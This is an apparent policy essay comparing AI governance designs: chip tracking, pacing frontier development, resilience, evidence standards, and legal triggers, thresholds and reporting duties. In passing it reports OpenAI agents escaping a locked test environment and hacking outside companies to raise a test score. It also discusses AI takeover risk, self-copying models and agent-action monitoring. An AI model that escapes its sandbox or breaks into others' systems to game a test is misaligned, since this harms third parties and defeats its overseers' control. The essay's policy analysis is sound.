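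His proposed halt relies on controlling AI chips. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large chip clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would weaken the ban, and verify one another's compliance. The ban applies to training because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters, and its owner could not prove to other states that no copies remained.

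Barnett lists 15 developments that could take this option away and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms that need ever less compute; new methods, such as letting models reason for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can copy itself and survive without human help |
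| Difficult | AI chips spreading too widely to track; chip production spreading too; training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the US and China |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The option could disappear quickly as algorithms improve. Estimates of how much better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. With the same training time, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the higher rate.

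Nobody knows the point of no return for any of these developments, and governments may recognize it only after they have passed it. Barnett therefore wants them to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centers, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the US and China. He considers the costs relatively small.

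Barnett's proposal would impose larger burdens than Winter and Bullock's. New chips would work only if they securely reported their location. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing time from large cloud companies, so a university that wanted its own cluster might not get one.

Another weakness of the argument from unknown thresholds is that it applies at any time. It would have been just as valid ten years ago, and it will remain valid however long AI stays safe. Barnett is more convincing when he describes conditions that favor governments now. These may not last, and anyone can check whether they are changing. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power.

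None of his five recommendations would stop one of the developments he lists, the improvement of algorithms, which would eventually defeat any limit based on compute. Tracking chips would therefore extend the period in which a halt is possible, but governments would still have to decide within that period, and he does not estimate how much longer it would be.

Winter and Bullock doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the long-term risk, because authoritarian states would carry on developing AI. Barnett agrees that a halt must be international. He cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the US and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, but says they might if they came to fear a race to catastrophe.

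### Slowing development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. In the text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to moderate the speed of automated AI development. Because they asked for the ability to slow down, their position is closer to Winter and Bullock's than the word "pacing" suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

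The signers turned to the government because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each player gains by defecting. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden". In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to slow down together.

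None of this settled what pacing would involve. In August, the AI Futures Project published four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, after spending most of a week working out proposals.

| Option | Example numbers | A weakness the project acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use 100 percent of their compute to serve customers | They could generate training data in advance and use it later |
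| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is less useful |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least 9 months ago | Auditors must judge which uses count as AI research |
| Ceiling on risk | About a 1 percent chance of AI takeover per company per month | Companies will press the assessors, and a hostile government could misuse the system |

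The project would begin with a pause if danger were close, then move to either the second or the third option, and introduce the ceiling once assessors were ready. The second option deals with the problem that regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant.

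In August the project's best guess at the ideal system was a ceiling, because a ceiling slows companies only when their work is dangerous. The 1 percent figure comes from spreading the project's 40 percent estimate of total risk, which Li Gan also used, over three companies. For comparison, the project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Li Gan's calculations showed that governments might be unable to keep both such a ceiling and a deadline.

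By late autumn the group favored a simpler rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors check the disclosures, and a cap then limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover. Governments would have to use the year to arrange something more durable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that the audits matter more than the exact cap, because a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

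The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. In August, some members thought starting immediately was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or weakly good. All of them wanted a moderate trial, such as a requirement to spend 5 to 20 percent of compute on safety. By November, Lifland wanted companies to begin as soon as possible.

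Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors slowing down without stopping. In September he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI's use in building its successors, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. (Anthropic has also delayed a training run of its own.)

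Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. That seems fair, but Lifland can't show that many years are necessary either, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

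The usual objection to the US slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months. But Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in the US, so the project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important advantage is compute, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over research, more chips mean more automated researchers, so a country with that advantage could slow down for a while and still finish first. This is a strong argument that a short delay would not give China the lead, but it is weaker support for a delay of several years, during which export controls might fail or China might build more of its own chips.

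Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has a more practical complaint, that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try it anyway, and fears that without better designs they will choose a flawed version. In one newer proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until developers can monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could manipulate the measure.

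### Strengthening society's defenses

Slowing a few companies accomplishes less if powerful models become widely available anyway. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect that to happen and would put more effort into *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

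Kapoor and colleagues regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. If AI designs a promising drug in a day, for example, the drug still has to pass clinical trials that take years. They want to know which parts of that process protect patients and which could safely go faster. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

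Governments can act on this view without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. A hospital that learns to fix software flaws within a day is safer from human hackers now and from AI agents later. Unlike a system for monitoring chips, this work is useful even if AI progress stalls.

If slow institutions delay AI's benefits, they will probably delay defenses against its risks too. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable computers, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that this is why institutions need reform, and they plan to study how to reform them. This answer is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can recover and learn from each incident, than for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer switch off.

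The argument also depends on how soon AI can do research on its own. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. If agents begin to pass, the case for relying on slow human institutions to moderate AI's effects will weaken, at least inside the companies that build it.

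The Institute for Progress combines resilience with preparation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its risks, so they looked for measures that make sense either way. They set five conditions. A measure should:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
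- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse

They recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, roughly eight times its current budget by LawAI's figure. They also call for technology to help society withstand disruption, better intelligence on Chinese AI, and ways for rival countries to verify how each other's data centers are being used. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would have the government encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety, defense and wider use of existing AI.

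These measures have small downsides compared with a pause, but governments might still regret some of them. A government that helped set danger thresholds might come under pressure to enforce them before it understood them well. Fist and colleagues would accept that risk because they worry that a frightened public might otherwise demand a cruder measure, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

### Which is harder to undo

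All these positions can appeal to option value, because each one protects a different choice.

| Policy | Choice it protects | What it could cost | Finding that would weaken the case most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Never regulating, or regulating differently | The chance to prevent early or permanent harm | Serious harm comes before a law can take effect |
| Prepare | Regulating well at short notice | Public money, and some risk of misuse | Danger arrives too suddenly for even a prepared government |
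| Track and concentrate chips | Halting development | Open access to hardware | Dangerous models soon need very few chips |
| Slow development | Solving safety problems before stronger models arrive | Earlier benefits, and perhaps a lead over China | Safety research achieves little in the extra time |
| Strengthen defenses | Leaving development and use largely free | Attention to stopping dangers at their source | Attacks improve faster than defenses |

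Much of the disagreement between Rinehart and Barnett is about whether a law or a technology is harder to undo. Rinehart worries about bad laws that stay in force, while Barnett worries about chips, algorithms and models that no law can take back. Both can be right, in which case the best early rules would be easy to repeal and would restrict only what companies can't reverse. A temporary rule on releasing the most capable models for download would meet both conditions, unlike a permanent licensing requirement for every AI product.

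Researchers also disagree about how much automated AI research would speed up AI progress. If it speeds progress up only slightly, governments will have time to observe harms and respond, which strengthens the cases for waiting and for building resilience. If it compresses years of progress into months, a legislature that starts drafting after the first clear sign will finish too late. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but think it much less clear how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. AI companies have the best evidence but disclose little of it, so settling the question of speed depends partly on whether governments require disclosure.

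Some of the disagreement would remain even with better facts. Winter and Bullock start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Someone who thinks extinction outweighs any benefit may accept that but want a halt anyway. Both sides could still agree on several first steps. Winter and Bullock, Barnett, Amodei, the AI Futures Project and the Institute for Progress all want outsiders to learn more about what happens inside AI companies.

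### How much evidence to require

The first *International AI Safety Report* describes an *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025, *Science*) argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and legally protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Under this approach, a shortage of evidence is a reason to pass certain laws early.

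In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that have never happened leave no record and companies control much of the information about their own models. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They list 15 goals for laws that would help find and study risks, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

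The two papers recommend largely the same first steps. They differ more in which mistake they warn against, and the comparison with tobacco shows why this difference matters. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was casting doubt on it. Nobody has comparable evidence that advanced AI will escape human control, so a person who asks for more evidence may simply want to know whether it will. But tobacco companies also withheld damaging research, and AI companies could do the same with their test results unless the law requires disclosure.

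A rule that costs more should have to meet a higher standard of proof. In the two-period example, if the government can repeal the rule and 30 percent of the harm comes early, a rule that costs 10 is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 17 percent. For an equally effective rule, the threshold would be 2 percent if it cost 1 and 50 percent if it cost 30. A reporting requirement prevents less harm directly, but it costs little and provides information that can improve later decisions, so it can be justified on much weaker evidence than a ban on training larger models.

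Barnett's argument is hardest to fit into this scheme, because he thinks convincing evidence of the worst dangers may not come in time. He notes that tests often miss important abilities. A government that accepts this has to act on theory and smaller incidents, which people interpret differently. For example, OpenAI's escaped agents showed that a model may break into other companies' systems to do well on a test, but not that such models could take over a country or that a slowdown would fix the fault. One official could reasonably respond with stricter rules for testing environments, and another with a cap on research into stronger models.

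People who want more evidence before acting could strengthen their position by saying what evidence would be enough. Rinehart would wait until governments "actually understand what needs to be regulated", but a legislator has no way to tell when that point has been reached. Barnett, who favors precautions, does not say what result would show they were unnecessary. If each side named a test result or a type of incident in advance, a legislature could write it into law.

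## Writing rules that can start, tighten or end on evidence

A legislature can specify in advance what evidence will make a rule start, tighten or end, so that it doesn't have to negotiate a new law each time. Drafters have six main tools for this, and most laws combine several of them.

| Tool | What officials observe | Who decides | What happens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measurement that reaches a set level | Whoever takes the measurement | A rule starts, or a review begins | The measurement moves and the danger doesn't, or the reverse |
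| Threshold | A feature of a model or company, such as training compute | The developer, subject to checks | Duties apply above the line | Technology changes and the line covers the wrong developers |
| Delegated definition | Whatever evidence an agency gathers | The agency, within legal limits | The definition changes without a new law | The agency moves slowly or listens mainly to companies |
| Scheduled review | How the rule has worked so far | An agency reports and the legislature responds | The legislature may amend the rule | Nobody acts on the report |
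| Expiry date | The calendar | The legislature, by voting to renew or not | The rule ends unless renewed | A useful rule lapses, or a useless one survives by habit |
| Reporting duty | Incidents, test results, spending | The company, which judges what qualifies | An agency learns about it | Vague wording brings too few reports or too many |

### One trigger in detail

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. The reasoning is sound, since AI that does most AI research could speed up its own improvement. But companies have published several percentages that might count as measures of this share, and some have already passed 50.

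| What the percentage measures | Company and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that AI does with no human involvement | Anthropic, August 2026 | 0% |
| Research and development that AI leads while people supervise | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
| Research and development in which AI is at least a collaborator | Anthropic, August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Code that AI writes | Anthropic, June 2026 | 80% |
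| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% |
| Checks on training runs that agents complete | OpenAI, October 2026 | 79% |

The 26 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for outsiders to follow progress inside AI companies. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share led by AI was under 1 percent in February.

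OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 46 percent of the tasks researchers chose to give them, up from 23 percent in March. This rate doesn't measure how much of the research agents did. If researchers hand over a tenth of their work and agents complete 46 percent of that, AI has done less than 5 percent of the research. The rate could fall as automation spreads, because researchers who trust their agents will give them harder tasks. Comparing OpenAI's 46 with Anthropic's 26 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has automated more.

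A success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs finished models. If a company gave its agents equal numbers of training-run checks and inference coding tasks, they would complete 52 percent overall. The same agents would complete 68 percent if they were given four checks for every coding task.

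Whether a success rate sets off a trigger can also depend on how uncertain outcomes are counted. OpenAI's September success charts left them out, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 30, and have uncertain results on the other 30. The success rate is 40 percent if the company counts the uncertain results as failures, but 57 percent if it leaves them out, and only the higher rate would set off a 50 percent trigger. The Rundown AI also reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

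The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June. A trigger based on how much code AI writes would have been met by then. But research also involves deciding what to try next. In an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult decisions of that kind, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

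Planners probably care most about how much faster research has become. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. In the simplest case, AI that instantly did half the work would double the speed of research, because people would have only the other half to do. A company where AI collaborates on over 90 percent of the work and still hasn't doubled its speed is therefore a long way from 90 percent automation, as measured by research speed.

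A usable trigger would have to specify:

- which work counts, and at which companies
- how independently AI must do it
- whether to weight tasks by number, hours or cost
- who takes the measurement, and from what records
- how often they take it, and how long it must stay above the line
- what happens next, and by when

How tasks are weighted can by itself decide the result. If AI does 90 one-hour tasks and people do 10 tasks of 40 hours each, AI has done 90 percent of the tasks but 18 percent of the work by hours. Weighting by hours seems better, provided the hours are those a skilled person would have needed, since an agent may finish in minutes. The evaluator should also come from outside the company. Anthropic used its own model to rate its automation, which is reasonable for a voluntary disclosure but not for a law that could restrict the company.

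Measurements would have to be frequent. An agency that measured every February would have recorded almost no AI-led research at Anthropic in 2026 and not looked again until 2027. The trigger must also be well below the level that worries people. Suppose a government needs nine months to prepare its response and wants to be ready when AI leads half of the research. If the share kept rising by about 4 percentage points a month, as it did at Anthropic between February and August, the trigger would have to be around 13 percent. Anthropic passed that level before the public had seen the measure.

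### What a trigger should set off

RAND's trigger only prompts planners to reconsider, so a false alarm would waste some staff time. A trigger that stopped companies from training new models would need a much more reliable measurement.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They see this partly as a sign that people can't easily choose the right threshold in advance, agree on its significance when AI crosses it, or foresee the right response. But the same history suggests that governments will let milestones pass if nobody has committed to act on them.

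A legislature could set a deadline that starts automatically and let an agency decide whether to regulate. Once the measurement crossed the threshold, the agency would have 90 days to propose a rule or publish its reasons for not proposing one. This would prevent officials from quietly ignoring the result, but would not force them to apply a remedy chosen years earlier.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety policies that set capability levels at which they must add safeguards or withhold a model (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Each policy covers one company's decisions and treats hazards separately, so it gives little guidance if, for example, a cyberattack disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans for specified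 scenarios. They could post bonds, which they would lose if the conditions they had named arose and they failed to act.

Triggers also need maintenance. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up. Without steady funding and specialist staff, continuous monitoring becomes an occasional check that gives no early warning.

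### How model thresholds age

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to individual models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to plan how to test for and prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added the cost condition because critics expected falling prices to push ever more ordinary models past the compute threshold.

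The cost condition accounts for cheaper chips but not for better training methods. As chips improve and 10^26 operations become cheaper, a dollar limit keeps small developers from coming under the rule by accident. But if training efficiency triples each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $11 million in two years, even if chip prices don't fall.

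In December 2024, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, one eighteenth of SB 1047's limit. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. To get the cost, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, so it does not show that someone could start a competitive AI company with $5.6 million.

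The comparison with SB 1047 is still fair, because the bill also counted only the computing cost of training a model, and it would not have covered V3. A developer that copies DeepSeek's published methods can skip much of the research that produced them, so the cost of one training run is the more relevant figure for such developers.

Leaving V3 out might not have been a mistake if the threshold was meant to cover only the few most expensive projects. But a legislature that wants to cover every model able to do a particular kind of damage can't rely on cost.

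Training compute has also become a weaker guide because it leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and usually does better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's threshold.

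Even counting the training operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include a failed run, generating artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. If an AI system above the threshold invents a more efficient design, should a later model that uses that design count as well? States could answer these questions differently, and developers near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the most favorable answer.

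Legislators could instead use a capability threshold, based on how a model performs in tests. This is closer to what they care about, but tests also go out of date. On a well-known exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models then scored too close together for the exam to distinguish them. Companies can also submit an unrepresentative model for testing. Sarma and colleagues recount that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered on a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released.

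Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities would probably appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A rule that applies only after someone has demonstrated the danger also can't help anyone discover it. Compute is probably best used to choose which models developers must test, and the test results can then be used to choose which stricter duties apply. A government would still need another way to find small models with unusual abilities.

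### Drawing the line around companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate large AI developers as organizations. A law might apply to every company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development, whatever models it builds. US law already regulates banks and insurers as organizations, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies that build frontier AI systems.

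The table compares two hypothetical thresholds, $100 million for a single training run and $1 billion a year for a company's AI research and development.

| Case | Line per training run | Line per company |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer trains a small but very capable model | Not covered | Covered |
| A new company spends $150 million on one model and little else | Covered | Not covered |
| A small company copies a cheap method and builds a dangerous model | Not covered | Not covered |
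| A large developer fails to protect research secrets | Covers the model, not the secrets | Covered |

A company threshold would have handled o1-mini better than SB 1047's threshold. It also avoids some of the confusion over DeepSeek's costs, since annual spending includes the failed experiments and early research that the price of a single training run leaves out. And it lets a regulator examine more than a model's properties, including whether an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems.

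However, a spending threshold is hard to apply to large companies. They use AI throughout their businesses, so the law would have to say which spending counts as AI research, and a company might move some of that spending to a partner or subsidiary. The more serious weakness is that the threshold could miss small developers. If efficient methods let a company with 30 employees train a model that helps people make pathogens, no sensible threshold would cover that company.

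Lawmakers have begun to combine company thresholds with other kinds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company thresholds should replace all others. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. This keeps the law narrow. It would cover more of the dangerous cases, but also more harmless ones, if exceeding either threshold were enough.

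### Letting an agency change the definition

A legislature can also let another body update a threshold that it expects to become outdated. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, while keeping the $100 million condition in the law.

The EU AI Act relies on this approach more heavily. An annex lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. The European Commission can add a use without a new law if the use falls within one of eight listed areas and is at least as risky as those already in the annex, although the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. The Commission can also change the threshold of 10^25 training operations above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

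Only new legislation, not the Commission, can add a ninth area or rewrite the Act's core definitions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* criticizes the definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Failures that spread through connected systems may be serious because nobody could foresee them. But fixed definitions let companies plan and prevent officials from expanding their own powers by reinterpreting a word.

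The same paper finds that none of the major AI governance frameworks it examined specifies what information should lead to a change. According to the paper, this isn't necessarily a defect, because very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. That is a fair reason to leave the decision to judgment, but a regulator could keep its discretion and still say in advance which kinds of incident would make it reconsider.

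An agency that can change a definition easily is easier to lobby. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that the most technically capable party will have a continuous opportunity to influence it. In AI, that party is usually the companies. US agencies that revise binding rules normally have to publish a proposal, accept comments and give reasons. This procedure is slow, but it exposes private lobbying and gives companies notice.

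The most flexible instruments are also the easiest to remove. President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave agencies considerable discretion, lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025.

### Was the EU's delay an adaptation?

The AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

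The Commission had a good practical reason to propose new dates, because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would explain how to comply. Without those standards, a company might spend heavily on a system that regulators later judged inadequate. Under the November 2025 proposal, the duties would have begun after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. That would have been a trigger in the full sense, based on the readiness of the rules themselves.

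The final amendment kept the dates and dropped the trigger. The duties will therefore start on those dates whether the standards arrive early or late. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause.

The case for delay rested on missing standards and the burden on business, not on anything officials had learned about AI's risks, such as finding less discrimination in hiring than they expected. The EU was responding to its own lack of preparation, under pressure from companies that stood to gain. The delay could still be justified, since an unclear rule can cost a lot and protect few people. But people whom biased hiring systems reject will wait another 16 months for the rules to protect them.

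The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI "nudification" apps from December 2, 2026. So the EU can change even the fixed parts of its law within about eight months when enough governments want to. This speed is useful in an emergency, but it means a company facing an unwelcome deadline may do better to lobby for a delay than to prepare.

### Reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review guarantees that someone will reexamine a rule. As passed in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. A review takes few resources and leaves a useful rule in force while officials study it, but a legislature can receive the report and do nothing.

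An annual review can also come too late, as Anthropic's jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months suggests. A legislature could require a review on a fixed date or when a trigger fires, whichever comes first.

An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, goes further by ending the rule unless the legislature votes to keep it. This helps because, as Winter and Bullock note, regulations tend to be harder to remove than people expect. In the two-period example, an early rule cost 12 if the legislature would certainly repeal it once it proved unnecessary, and 16 if there was only an even chance of repeal. An expiry date could save the difference of 4 by ending an unnecessary rule by default.

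But a needed rule may also lapse. Suppose 30 percent of the harm would come in the first period, leaving 140 of the total 200. If the system is dangerous and the rule lapses, society saves the rule's cost of 10 but suffers harm of 140, a net loss of 130. Since the chance of danger is 20 percent, each percentage point of risk that a needed rule will lapse adds 0.26 to the expected cost. An expiry date is worthwhile here only if that risk is below about 15 percent.

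Expiry dates can fail either because lawmakers make temporary rules permanent or because they let widely supported rules lapse. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed on September 30, 2025, despite broad support, because Congress was deadlocked over government funding. Congress revived the law in November.

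Expiry dates therefore suit costly rules that could lapse for a few months with little harm. They are a poor fit for a ban on releasing models that could help someone start an epidemic, since a release during a lapse could not be undone. For a rule like that, the legislature could instead set a review date and a simple procedure for repeal.

### Deciding what companies must report

Triggers, reviews and updated definitions need information that companies hold. A reporting duty supplies it only if the law clearly defines what companies must report. Khan cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

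The wording of a reporting rule can greatly change how many reports an agency receives, as Anthropic's monitoring figures show. In August 2026 its systems examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in every 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another system flagged about 100,000 conversation records a week for further review and sent the most serious 50 or so to human reviewers. If a law required reports of every blocked action, an agency would receive more than 20,000 a month from Anthropic alone, compared with about 200 if the law covered only cases that reached human review.

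The smaller number is manageable, but it lets the company control what the government learns, because the company decides which cases its staff review. An agency could accept the 200 reports and also examine a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the company's filter was missing serious cases, with far less work than reading everything.

Khan adds that a workable rule needs a deadline, a named recipient and protection for confidential material. Reporting also works badly for models that people can download, because the developer can't see what users do with them.

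### Why every design depends on the agency

A precise threshold achieves little if nobody can test the models above it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed requiring the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The White House's executive order that month relied on voluntary arrangements instead.

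OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making evaluations mandatory once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose CAISI has two teams and each needs six weeks to evaluate a model, so the agency can evaluate about 17 models a year. If five developers each release six qualifying models that year, 13 of the 30 will reach the public without a finished evaluation. Khan concludes that the requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, and that it constrains them least when the agency is busiest.

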